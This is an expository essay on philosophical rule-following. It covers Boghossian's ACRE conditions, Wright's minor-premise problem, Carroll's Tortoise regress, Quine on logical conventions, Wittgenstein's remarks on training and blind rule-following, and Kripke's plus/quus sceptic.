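# Following a rule without grasping reasons: Boghossian's inference problem and Wright's minor-premise problem

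## What following a rule involves, and which reasons a follower can lack

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of mind and language, concerns how people act on general instructions, such as how a chess player applies the rule for castling in a position she has never seen, or how a speaker who has learned the word "red" applies it to a new object. A rule in this sense has the form "if condition C holds, do A", or "if C holds, you may do A". Because the rule is general, anyone who follows it must somehow get from the rule to the particular case. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this step a philosophical problem in the mid-twentieth century. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright, who discussed the problem with each other for some twenty years, each found grounds for doubting that the step can always be a piece of reasoning.

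Boghossian's and Wright's arguments bear on whether someone who cannot say why a rule holds, or why it applies in a particular case, can know how to go on following it. A new employee may answer emails as soon as they arrive because that is the office policy, without knowing what the policy is for. A child may call a new object red and, when asked why, have nothing to add except that it is red. The employee lacks a reason for the rule, while the child lacks a reason for applying the word to this object, and the difference is important.

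Boghossian's standard example of a rule is about email. In *Rules, Meaning and Intention* (2005), Boghossian states it as "Answer any email immediately upon receipt!" *Epistemic Rules* (2008) and *Blind Rule-Following* (2012), also by Boghossian, limit the rule to emails that call for an answer. This small change means that a follower has to judge whether a message needs a reply. A receipt from an online shop, for example, doesn't need one.

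The email rule is a command, while the rule for castling is a permission. Boghossian points out that the permission can't be restated as a command, because "If the configuration is C, castle!" would oblige a player to castle at every opportunity. He suspects that statements about what one may or must do are more basic than commands, but his account of rule-following covers both.

### Conforming and following

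Suppose an office worker answers a colleague's email as soon as it arrives. She has conformed to the email rule, in that she has behaved as it requires. To follow the rule, she would have to act because she accepts it, and her quick reply does not show that she did. Any stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules. Hers also fits "answer colleagues before lunch" and "answer whatever comes in on a Tuesday", and as Boghossian says, it would be absurd to credit her with following every rule that her behaviour fits. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, gives an example from chess. A player who has never heard of castling never breaks the rule for it, since she never castles. Nobody could tell from her moves alone whether she was ignorant of the rule or knew it and chose not to castle.

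So conforming to a rule is not sufficient for following it. It is not necessary either, because Boghossian describes two ways in which someone can follow a rule and still fail to do what it requires. She may not notice that the rule's condition holds, say because the email went to her spam folder. Or she may notice and try to act but make a mistake, such as writing the reply and forgetting to press "send". In both cases she is still following the rule. For this reason Wright avoids describing following as conforming with something added.

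Another view is that a person follows a rule when others can correctly use the rule to judge what she does. Boghossian sees a persistent tendency towards this view in the literature. Some of Wright's opening remarks suggest it, though Boghossian is not confident that Wright holds it. Boghossian gives two counterexamples. Nora, at the roulette table, has a hunch that the next number will be 36 and bets all her money on it. Her belief is irrational, and anyone may criticise it, because she has no good evidence for it. But it is a one-off hunch, and she is not following a rule in having it. Peter throws an envelope from UNICEF in the bin without opening it. Moral norms apply to what he does, even if he has no standing policy about charity envelopes.

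Boghossian's earlier formulation distinguishes following a rule by "normative assessment relative to an accepted commitment". The standards of truth and evidence apply to Nora's belief whether or not she accepts them. The office worker who forgets to press "send" falls short in a further way, because she has failed to keep a commitment she accepted.

Acceptance also has to produce the act in the right way. Boghossian imagines that a malicious scientist, who accepts the rule that Boghossian should answer email on receipt, programs Boghossian's brain to do it, as if he were a zombie. The scientist's acceptance of the rule helps to cause the replies. One might perhaps say that Boghossian's brain follows the rule, but Boghossian does not, because the rule is not his own reason for replying.

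### The ACRE model

Out of these cases Boghossian draws four conditions. If a person S follows a rule R, "if C, do A", then:

- **Acceptance:** S has somehow accepted R.
- **Correctness:** relative to that acceptance, S acts correctly if C holds and S does A.
- **Explanation:** S's acceptance of R explains S's doing A.
- **Rationalisation:** S's acceptance of R rationalises S's doing A, which is to say that it makes the act reasonable from S's own point of view.

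Wright restated the conditions and coined the acronym ACRE for them. In *Rule-Following II*, a survey of the recent debate, Reiland (2024) keeps Boghossian's order and uses ACER instead.

Boghossian includes the word "somehow" in the first condition to leave open what accepting a rule involves. With the email rule, a person adopts a policy and later answers an email because that is her policy, but accepting a rule may not always work like that. In 2008 Boghossian added to the second condition that S acts "incorrectly otherwise". Taken literally, this implies that someone makes a mistake by sending no reply on a day when no email came, and that a chess player who is free to castle makes a mistake by choosing another move. The 2012 version omits these words. Neither version specifies how S gets from the general rule to this particular email. Wright finds it natural to suppose that she reasons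 her way there, and both philosophers later derive a regress from that supposition.

The fourth condition uses "rationalises" rather than "justifies". Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Wittgenstein set off the modern debate, wrote "justifies", and Boghossian thinks this was a mistake, because people follow bad rules as well as good ones. His example is the gambler's fallacy, the idea that black is due after a long run of reds. A gambler who accepts the rule "after a long run of reds, bet heavily on black" sees such a run and bets heavily on black. Nothing justifies the bet, since earlier spins don't affect the next one. But the bet makes sense given the rule he accepts, and it would be odd of him to bet on anything else. A rule can justify an act only if the rule is itself justified, but it can make the act reasonable from the agent's own point of view as long as the agent accepts it.

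None of the four conditions requires the rule to be good or the follower to know of anything good about it. The new employee's office policy may be terrible and break up everybody's working day. She meets all four conditions if she accepts the policy and replies because she accepts it, even if she has never wondered what it is for. The model does not address whether ignorance of the policy's purpose leaves her less able to handle an unfamiliar case.

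Boghossian intends the four conditions to apply to whole people. They concern what philosophers call the personal level, which is what somebody thinks and does for reasons, as opposed to the subpersonal level, which is what goes on in her brain or in a mechanism. He starts with people because the person, rather than any part of her brain, works out what to believe. Boghossian holds that when someone adds 68 and 57 and comes to believe that the answer is 125, she knows in some sense why she believes it. The answer does not strike her as a blind guess from some inner mechanism that happens to be reliable.

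Boghossian also allows a thinner, subpersonal notion of following a rule, which keeps acceptance, correctness and explanation but drops rationalisation. A pocket calculator follows the rule for addition in this sense. Its programming explains its answers, but it does not act for reasons, so it has no point of view from which the rule could make those answers reasonable. Whether the same is true of more capable machines is a separate dispute.

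### Application reasons and rationales

"For a reason" can mean two things when the subject is a rule. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) illustrates the difference with a son who asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed the bank, stood trial and was found guilty. Had the son asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father might have answered that it protects good people from bad ones. The first answer refers to what J had already done, while the second refers to the future effects of having prisons. Rawls assigns the first kind of answer to the judge, who asks whether J broke the law and what penalty it carries, and the second to the legislator, who asks whether the law is worth having.

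Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it would license punishing the innocent. It also applies to what a follower of a rule may know or fail to know. An application reason is a reason for thinking that the rule requires this act in this case. The rationale is the purpose or justification for having the rule. For the email rule, an application reason might be that this is a newly arrived email whose sender has asked a question. The rationale might be that the firm loses customers when it keeps them waiting.

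People very often know what a rule requires without knowing the reasons for it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz therefore called rules opaque. A driver who knows that she must stop at a red light does not learn from the rule what is good about stopping. Hass (2020), in *The Opaqueness of Rules*, replies that rules are opaque only on the surface. Somebody had to choose the rule over the alternatives, and choosing something means thinking it better in at least some respect. So anyone who knows that an authority issued the rule also knows that the authority saw some value in it. Hass limits the argument to rules that an authority has deliberately laid down, and for those it seems right. But the follower learns only that the rule had some purpose, and to settle a doubtful case she would need to know what that purpose was.

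Suppose the new employee gets a chat message instead of an email. With an email, she can see that it is an email, that it calls for an answer, and therefore that she must answer it now. But she is unsure whether she must also answer the chat message now. If the policy is meant to keep customers from ever waiting, she should answer a customer's question in chat as promptly as one sent by email. If it is meant to keep the inbox empty, the chat message can wait until the afternoon. She can't work out which purpose the policy has from what she understands about the email cases.

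If the wording of the email policy is final, the policy clearly does not cover chat messages, and an employee who relies on it to answer one at once has made up a wider rule of her own. Often, though, the wording is not final. People state policies loosely, expect others to apply them sensibly, and complain when someone uses the exact wording as an excuse. An employee may also have picked up the practice from colleagues without ever hearing it put into words. In such cases it is open to dispute whether answering the chat message at once counts as applying the old rule or adopting a new one, and it is natural to consult the rationale.

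Boghossian's and Wright's arguments concern application reasons. The question behind them, as Wright puts it, is "How can I tell what the rule I grasp requires of me here?" In the title *Rule-Following without Reasons* (2007), Wright uses "reasons" to mean prior judgements that would show the follower what the rule requires, such as a chess player's judgement that neither her king nor her rook has moved. Wright claims that in the simplest cases, such as calling a thing red, the follower has no such judgement to go on. The title could be misread as referring to people who do not know what colour words are for.

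A follower can lack one kind of reason while having the other. The new employee has an application reason for every email she answers but no rationale. A speaker might know why it is useful for a community to have a word for red, yet be unable to cite anything from which she inferred that this tomato is red. So even if Wright is right about the simplest cases, knowing a rule's purpose could still help people apply it to new ones. Whether it does is a question about the rationale and needs separate evidence. Evidence that it does help would not refute Wright's argument, because it would not show how people recognise the cases that the purpose picks out.

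### Demonstration and explanation

How a person learns a rule affects which of these reasons she has. Demonstration is teaching by showing correct instances, as when the newcomer sits beside an experienced colleague and watches her answer each email as it comes in. Explanation can mean telling him what the rule is ("answer any email that calls for an answer immediately") or why it holds ("we lost two clients last year because we were slow").

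Any finite set of examples fits many rules, which is a problem for teaching a rule by demonstration. A morning of prompt replies fits the email rule, but also a rule about clients and a rule about mornings. Philip Pettit, whose book *Rules, Reasons and Norms* Boghossian discusses in his 2005 paper, accepts this but argues that examples can still exemplify one definite rule for a particular learner. If the examples give her an inclination to go on in a certain way, the rule is the one that her inclination matches under favourable conditions. Boghossian doubts that this picks out a rule, because which conditions are favourable depends on what one is trying to detect. The shape of a large object is easiest to see from some distance, and its texture from close up. One would therefore need to know which rule the learner was following before one could say which conditions were favourable for following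 it. This objection applies to Pettit's account of what makes it one rule and not another. It does not cast doubt on the fact that learners who have seen the same examples mostly go on in the same way, which Wright, in his reading of Wittgenstein, treats as a basic fact about human beings.

A learner who is told the rule has something to cite. If asked why he answered, he can say that this was an email and that it called for an answer. Someone who learned only by demonstration may do just as well but have no such reply ready, and some rules that people seem to follow are ones nobody can state. Boghossian remarks that linguists have worked for years on the rules of syntax without producing a statement of them that is free of counterexamples. Even a rule stated in words leaves some doubt, because the learner has to understand the words, and whatever a teacher says in explaining a rule can be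 interpreted in more than one way. For example, the learner may not know whether an automatic calendar invitation calls for an answer.

An explanation of why the rule holds may settle both that and the chat message. But it helps only a learner who can already tell a customer from a colleague and a delay from a prompt reply. He may have learned some of those distinctions through further explanations, but for a word like "red" a teacher can offer little except examples.

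## 1895 to 1953: Carroll's regress of premises and Wittgenstein on training

A learner who understands every word of an explanation still has to act on it. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the *Alice* books, published *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short comic dialogue about a character who accepts everything he hears but never acts on it. In an introduction of the same title, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although serious logicians had immediately answered his "barbershop" paradox the year before. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

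### Carroll's added premises

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a small part of Euclid's first proof:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise describes two readers who would not accept Z. One grants that Z follows from A and B but doesn't accept A and B. The other accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it by logic to accept Z.

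Achilles naturally asks the Tortoise to accept the missing conditional. It agrees, as soon as he has entered it in his notebook:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles now says that the Tortoise must accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. But that is another conditional, the Tortoise points out, and someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it was true. So Achilles writes it down as well:

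(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D and asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles answers that Logic would take it by the throat and tell it that it had no choice. Whatever Logic has to tell is worth writing down, says the Tortoise, and Achilles adds:

(E) If A and B and C and D are true, Z must be true.

When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps, has several million to go, and is no closer to Z than when he started.

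The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles asks it to accept, but it does not draw the conclusion. Whenever Achilles states the step to Z as a further premise, the Tortoise accepts that too, and then has a longer list of premises from which it has not inferred Z. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot function as just another premise. Modus ponens, for example, permits a reasoner to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". The Tortoise would have to use this rule to get from A, B and C to Z. In D, Achilles states what the rule permits in this case, but the Tortoise can accept D as true without making the inference.

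The argument about the triangle has the same form as the reasoning one might attribute to an office worker with an email policy. A is the general premise, B brings the present case under it, and Z is the conclusion. An employee who behaved like the Tortoise would accept the policy, notice that an email calling for an answer had arrived, and wait for someone to tell her that she must therefore answer it. If her manager sent a memo telling her so, she would accept it as another premise and keep waiting.

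The original argument was valid and complete, as Wright (2018) explains in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, but the Tortoise persuades Achilles that the step from A and B to Z lacks a premise. Wright distinguishes this from a demand he names after the Tortoise, that nobody can gain knowledge by an inference without already knowing that the rules she uses are valid. Someone could make that demand of an argument while agreeing that it had all the premises it needed. Wright thinks the demand is far too strong, because children who have no concept of validity learn things by reasoning, much as they learn things by looking without knowing how their eyes work. Boghossian's later regress concerns the act of inferring, so unlike Carroll's, it would arise even if Achilles had never agreed to add a premise.

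### Quine on conventions

The American philosopher W. V. Quine cites Carroll in *Truth by Convention* (1936), where he considers the view that logical truths are true because people have adopted conventions for words such as "if", "not" and "every". There are infinitely many such truths, so nobody could adopt them one at a time. The conventions have to be general, and someone has to derive the particular truths from them.

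Suppose that one of the conventions concerns "if", and that two statements, S and "if S, then T", are already true. In a simplified form, the derivation of T runs as follows:

1. For every x and y, if x is true and "if x, then y" is true, then y is to be true. (This is the convention.)
2. S is true, and "if S, then T" is true.
3. If S is true and "if S, then T" is true, then T is to be true. (From 1.)
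4. T is to be true. (From 2 and 3.)

The step from 1 to 3 applies a general statement to an instance, and Quine grants for the sake of argument that a further convention authorises it. But the step from 2 and 3 to 4 is itself modus ponens, which the convention was supposed to establish. Appealing to the convention again to authorise the step to 4 means applying it to a new pair of statements, which requires another step of the same kind. Quine sums up the difficulty by saying that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

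He adds that communicating the conventions raises the same problem. The conventions contain the words "if" and "every", so only someone who already understood those words could understand the conventions meant to give them their meaning.

Quine then considers the view that people adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, if at all, just as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. This view avoids the regress because nobody has to infer what to do from a general statement. Quine concedes that it fits what people actually do, but he objects that it is hard to say what adopting an unstated convention consists in, since someone who has adopted one may behave just like someone who has not. When people agree that "Cambridge" with nothing added will refer to the English city, their agreement helps to explain how they later use the name. But if nobody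 could have stated a convention beforehand, Quine suspects that calling it a "convention" adds nothing to the fact that people firmly accept the truths of logic.

His complaint is a version of the problem about conforming and following. It is also a weaker charge than the regress, which alleges an impossibility rather than a lack of explanatory force. Gómez-Torrente (2020), in *Sobre el regreso de Carroll, el convencionalismo y los fundamentos*, argues that Quine's use of Carroll leaves one especially genuine kind of conventionalism about logic unrefuted. The regress does succeed against the idea that stated conventions come first and the practice of reasoning follows from them. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) point out that people could not follow the conventions unless they already had the ability to apply them and derive consequences from them. The philosopher Peter Winch had drawn a similar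 moral from Carroll's dialogue, writing that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*).

### The pupil who adds two

If applying a rule is an ability, how does a teacher get a pupil to acquire it? Many of the numbered remarks in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, are about this question. Wittgenstein often writes them as exchanges with an unnamed objector.

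The best-known pupil appears in §185 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). His teacher has taught him to obey orders of the form "+n", so at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. He has done exercises and passed tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at what he has done, but he doesn't understand. When she says that she meant him to add two, he replies that he thought this was how he was supposed to do it, and that he went on in the same way.

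Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". If n is the number of steps from zero, the teacher had in mind the function f(n) = 2n. The pupil's answers fit a different function g, where g(n) = 2n for n up to 500 and g(n) = 1000 + 4(n − 500) after that, until the series reaches 2000. The two functions give the same values for the first 501 terms, so no exercise on numbers up to 1000 could have revealed the difference. If the teacher had tested him up to a million, he might have diverged later.

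Explaining the rule better might not have helped, because the pupil could misunderstand the new explanation too. If the teacher tells him to do the same thing at every step, he will believe that he already has, and what counts as doing the same thing at 1000 is what they disagree about. She could instead tell him always to write the next number but one. The objector proposes this in §186, and Wittgenstein replies that the question was what follows from that sentence at any given point. She might do better by pointing out that the last digits should run 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. Many pupils would then see their mistake, since 1004 breaks this pattern. But a pupil who understood "add two" as changing at 1000 could understand the remark about last digits in the same way, as true only up to 1000.

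So a further explanation meets the same difficulty as the examples did, because the pupil has to apply its words to numbers he has not reached before. In §145, where the exercise is easier and the teacher underlines the recurring digits, Wittgenstein remarks that the effect of any further explanation depends on the pupil's reaction. He invented these pupils so that readers would compare ordinary pupils with them and notice how much teachers rely on ordinary reactions.

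Having the right formula in mind would not be enough for understanding either. In §151 one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to find the principle. The watcher may think of the formula n² + n − 1, notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just feel that the series is easy and carry on. In each case he may say "Now I can go on". But the formula could occur to someone who didn't understand it, and Wittgenstein also describes a person who continues the series correctly without using a formula.

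### The regress of interpretations

People often add an explanation to an instruction that could be misunderstood. In §86, Wittgenstein describes a builder's assistant who has a table with written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. The assistant has learned to read the table straight across, so he looks up a sign and fetches the kind of stone pictured opposite. But someone could read it diagonally, going from each sign to the picture one row down. The builder could prevent this by supplying a diagram of horizontal arrows, but then the assistant might need a rule for reading the arrows, and so on.

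In §198 the objector concludes that a rule can't show anyone what to do, because whatever a person does will agree with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets" and cannot support it. In §201 he sets out the resulting paradox. If every action can be made out to accord with a rule, it can also be made out to conflict with the rule, so there is neither accord nor conflict. He thinks this reveals a mistaken assumption, that anyone who grasps a rule must interpret it. He uses "interpret" strictly, to mean replacing one expression of the rule with another. He argues that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people exhibit it when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. Saul Kripke later built a sceptical argument about meaning on this paradox.

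This closely resembles Carroll's dialogue, because in both cases somebody tries to bridge the gap between an instruction and an act by adding another sentence. But the Tortoise and the pupil fail in different ways. The Tortoise knows what C means and which conclusion Achilles wants it to draw, but does not draw it. The pupil acts at once and with confidence, but writes the wrong number. Carroll's regress is about how to get from accepted sentences to a conclusion, whereas the regress of interpretations is about what makes one act rather than another the one the rule requires.

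Wittgenstein explains the connection between a signpost and what a walker does by saying that she has learned to react to the signpost in a particular way. The objector protests that this gives only the cause of her behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that he has also indicated that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. He adds in §202 that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

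This partly answers Quine's complaint about conventions that people adopt through behaviour. A single person who turned left at a post might be doing anything. Where people put up signposts, consult them and complain when one points the wrong way, there is much more evidence that someone who turns left is following the sign. But the custom doesn't settle whether a particular walker turned because of the sign or only happened to go where it points, and Wittgenstein says little about what that difference involves.

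### What a teacher can show and what she can say

Wittgenstein says in §210 that he gives the pupil every explanation he can give himself. He is answering an objector who thinks the teacher understands the whole series, shows the pupil part of it through examples, and leaves him to guess the rest. If the teacher asks herself why 1002 comes after 1000, she can only tell herself that she is adding two, which she has already told the pupil. She had not thought of each of the infinitely many steps in advance. She did know all along that 1002 was the next number, but in §187 Wittgenstein takes this to mean roughly that she would have said "1002" if anyone had asked her.

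In §208 Wittgenstein describes how he would teach words such as "same" and "regular" to someone who did not yet have the concepts. He would show the pupil the same colours, lengths and shapes, and get him to find and produce them. He would also get the pupil to continue an ornamental pattern, and guide him by agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. When he teaches like this, Wittgenstein says, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself."

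A teacher's demonstration can convey more than she can put into words, even though she has no secret information about how the series continues. She can give the pupil practice and correct him as he goes, which changes how he reacts. Stating the rule would do this only if he already reacted to the statement in the right way. She can also let him see or hear something that she could hardly describe. Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be surprising if someone knew the height in feet and could not say it, but not if someone knew the sound of a clarinet and could not put it into words. The obvious way to teach that sound is to play a clarinet.

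For the same reason, Wittgenstein does not consider examples a second-best method. In §71 he imagines explaining what a game is by describing games, and argues that this is no less direct than giving a definition, because people can misunderstand any general definition too.

Explanations can still be useful. Wittgenstein says in §87 that an explanation serves to remove or prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, and that it need not rule out every misunderstanding someone could imagine. Whether an instruction is exact enough also depends on its purpose. A joiner, for example, doesn't need to know the width of a table to a thousandth of an inch.

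The claim that a teacher communicates no less than she knows is plausible for "same" and "add two", but it would be false of many ordinary rules. For example, a manager might demonstrate an email policy without mentioning its rationale. Wittgenstein's argument in §208 concerns concepts so basic that the teacher has no such rationale to leave out.

### Augustine's child

Wittgenstein opens the *Investigations* with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine recalls that when his elders named something and moved towards it, he grasped that they were using the sound to refer to the thing. He used their faces, gestures and tone of voice to work out what they wanted, gradually learned which words stood for which objects, and then expressed his own desires with those words. Wittgenstein had also opened the earlier *Brown Book*, dictated in the 1930s, with Augustine's account of learning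 names.

An adult can learn words in this way, but only because she already knows a good deal. In the *Blue Book* (Ludwig Wittgenstein Project text), Wittgenstein imagines someone pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The hearer could take "tove" to mean pencil, round, wood, one or hard. One might object that she could consider these possibilities only if she already had another language. Wittgenstein accepts that this objection has force if "interpretation" just means translation into words. He later gives a similar example from chess in §31 of the *Investigations*, where the words "this is the king" tell someone how to use the piece only if she already knows what a piece in a game is.

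He applies this to Augustine in §32. A traveller in a strange country often has to guess what the inhabitants mean when they point and speak, and sometimes guesses wrong. According to Wittgenstein, Augustine describes a child as if it were such a traveller, who "already had a language, only not this one", or as if it could already think but not yet speak, with thinking being something like talking to itself. A child who guessed that "red" referred to a ball's colour, and not its shape, would need to have the idea of colour before anyone had taught it a colour word.

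Wittgenstein's alternative is training. In §2 he imagines a language that consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls out a word and his assistant brings the stone. When a child learns such a language, Wittgenstein writes in §5, "the teaching of language is not explanation, but training". A teacher who points to a slab and says "slab" is establishing a connection between the word and the thing, not giving a definition, because the child can't yet ask what anything is called. The child also learns to fetch slabs as part of this training. With a different training, the same pointing would have produced a different understanding.

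These remarks show how much Augustine takes for granted. They don't prove that infants have no concepts before they have words, and someone who believes they have them could accept Wittgenstein's description of Augustine's child and see nothing wrong with it. Wright later relied on the rejection of Augustine's picture in his minor-premise problem, so he needs more support for that rejection than §32 alone provides.

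### Acting without reasons

On Wittgenstein's view, even the pupil's teacher soon runs out of reasons for writing 1002. In §211 the objector asks how the pupil can know how to continue a pattern by himself, whatever instruction he receives. Wittgenstein responds by asking how he, Wittgenstein, knows. If the question is whether he has reasons, he answers that they "will soon give out" and that he will then act without them. In §217 he compares running out of reasons to digging until he reaches bedrock and his spade turns, when he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

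Wittgenstein says only that the reasons soon give out. The teacher can say that she wrote 1002 because she is adding two and had reached 1000, but she will run out of reasons if asked why 1002 counts as adding two to 1000. Someone who has run out of reasons may already have given several good ones, so the passage does not support the idea that rule-followers never have application reasons.

Blind rule-following gets its name from the last sentence of §219, "I obey the rule blindly." Wittgenstein is discussing the feeling that all the steps in a series have somehow already been taken and that the rule traces them out through the whole of space. He doubts that it would help if this were so, and keeps the description only as a symbolic way of saying how following a rule strikes him. Just before the sentence about blindness, he writes, "When I obey a rule, I do not choose." The follower does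 not consider both 1002 and 1004 and then pick one. "Blindly" refers to this absence of choice, not to recklessness or ignorance of the rule's purpose. In §238 Wittgenstein compares the way he draws a rule's consequences to calling a colour "blue", which he does as a matter of course.

Someone who follows a rule blindly in this sense can still be guided by it. In §228 Wittgenstein speaks of looking to the rule for instruction and then acting without appealing to anything else. Wright, by contrast, came to conclude that in the most basic cases nothing really guides the follower.

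Wittgenstein objects to the idea that a pupil who acts without reasons is following an intuition, or inner voice, that tells him what to write. The pupil would then have to know how to obey the intuition, which could mislead him as easily as guide him. Wittgenstein also compares rule-following with inspiration. In §237 a man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line, which he treats as his rule, while the other point draws a second line. As he goes he opens and closes the compasses with great care, watching the first line as though it determined what he did. Observers cannot find any regularity in what he does or learn to do it from him. Wittgenstein thinks people might say that the line seems to intimate to the man which way to go, but that it is not a rule. Unlike him, the teacher who writes 1002 without further reasons can teach others to do what she does and can tell when they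 have gone wrong.

### Agreement in judgements

Teaching of this kind works only if most pupils respond to it in much the same way. In §240 Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule, and he counts this lack of dispute as part of the framework within which language works. The objector then accuses him of holding that human agreement decides what is true or false. He denies this in §241, replying that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is agreement "in form of life", not in opinions.

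Wittgenstein goes further in §242, where he says that communication requires agreement in definitions and also, "queer as this may sound", in judgements. His example is measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from reporting a result, but some constancy in the results is part of what measuring is. If people who used the same ruler on the same table kept getting wildly different lengths, we could not call what they were doing measuring. Most people can still be wrong about the table's length on a particular occasion, because they may have misread the ruler.

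For the pupil, this means that there is such a thing as adding two, which he can get wrong, only because people who have had the usual training nearly always agree about what comes next. But the fact that most people would write 1002 is not what makes 1004 wrong. Some readers will feel that this leaves out the main point, why the pupil has made a mistake and isn't just doing something different.

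### How much Wittgenstein meant to explain

Interpreters disagree about whether Wittgenstein was trying to explain what following a rule consists in. In §109 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he demands that philosophers "do away with all explanation" and replace it with description. He says in §126 that philosophy neither explains nor deduces anything, and in §128 that if anyone did advance theses in philosophy, everyone would agree to them. He means philosophical explanations, such as a theory of what meaning consists in, not a teacher's explanation of "add two".

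The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the dispute. John McDowell takes Wittgenstein's remarks at face value. On his reading, the paradox depends on the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can determine what accords with it, and once readers give up that assumption, no problem remains for a theory to solve. Barry Stroud similarly thinks that the paradox expresses an impossible demand for facts and rules that could get people into language without their already understanding one. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* doubts that the question goes away, since one can still ask what makes it possible for words to have standards of correct use at all.

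Others think a philosopher can say something informative about rule-following without reducing it to anything simpler. William Child finds material for such an account in Wittgenstein's remarks. Claudine Verheggen argues that a person can have a language only if she is aware that she might be mistaken, and that this awareness requires interacting with another person and a world they share. Wright warns against giving up too soon on questions about what meaning and intention consist in.

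The text gives some support to both sides. Sections 109–128 are hard to read as a preface to a theory. But Wittgenstein also writes that it is not possible for only one person to have obeyed a rule, and only once. Philosophers have argued about that claim ever since, so it does not look like the kind of philosophical thesis that, according to §128, everyone would agree to. He calls it a note on the grammar of the expression "to obey a rule", which fits McDowell's reading better, but a claim about grammar can still need defending.

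Hannah Ginsborg accepts that explanation must stop somewhere but thinks that McDowell stops too early. In *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), she argues that the idea of going on from "0, 2, 4, 6, 8…" is more fundamental than that of applying the rule "add two", and helps to explain how people come to grasp rules. On this view, the pupil who writes 1004 makes a mistake more basic than breaking a rule. A child who has only seen examples could therefore continue a series rightly or wrongly before she has any rule to consult. She also brings her sense of how to go on to the teaching, and Ginsborg holds that such inclinations are simply distinctive of human nature.

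## 1982 to 2001: Kripke's sceptic and the appeal to intentions

Wittgenstein's pupil gives an unexpected answer. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked instead what entitles an ordinary person to give the expected one. His book presents a sceptic who denies that there are any facts about what people mean by their words. Kripke did not endorse the argument; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he was setting out Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

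### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she meant by it in the past was not addition but "quaddition", or "quus". Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the definition:

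- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false.

The sceptic allows Jones to know everything about her past behaviour and everything that has gone through her mind. For this reason Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argued that the challenge only looks like a challenge about knowledge. If Jones knows all this and still cannot find a fact that made it true that she meant addition, there is no such fact. The sceptic talks about the past because he and Jones need to use words to have the discussion, but if nothing made it true that she meant addition last year, nothing makes it true now.

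Jones might reply that she learned addition as a method, not from a list of sums. The method was to count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic answers that she has also applied "count" to only finitely many heaps, so he can raise the same doubt about what she meant by it.

Kripke demands that any answer to the sceptic identify the fact that made it true that Jones meant addition and not quaddition. It must also show how she is justified in answering 125, since otherwise her answer would be arbitrary. Philosophers disagree about this second demand. Some take Kripke to mean that words place speakers under obligations, but he said in a 2021 seminar that he had only conditional obligations in mind, such as what Jones should say if she wants to keep to her earlier meaning. On Reiland's reading, whatever gives "+" its meaning for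 Jones must guide her use of it and rationalise her answer, much as an accepted rule must on the ACRE model.

### Finitude and error

The finitude problem is an objection to the obvious suggestion that Jones meant addition because she was disposed to give sums. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. This rules out quaddition as first defined, but Kripke redefines it so that it agrees with addition for all numbers that Jones could handle and gives 5 for larger ones. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to give their sum, so her dispositions fit both functions.

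The other difficulty is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determined what she meant, she would mean by "+" a function whose value for 19 and 19 is 28, and her answer would be correct. Boghossian's example is someone who calls horses "horse" and, on dark nights, calls some cows "horse" too. On the dispositional view, that person's word "horse" would apply to those cows.

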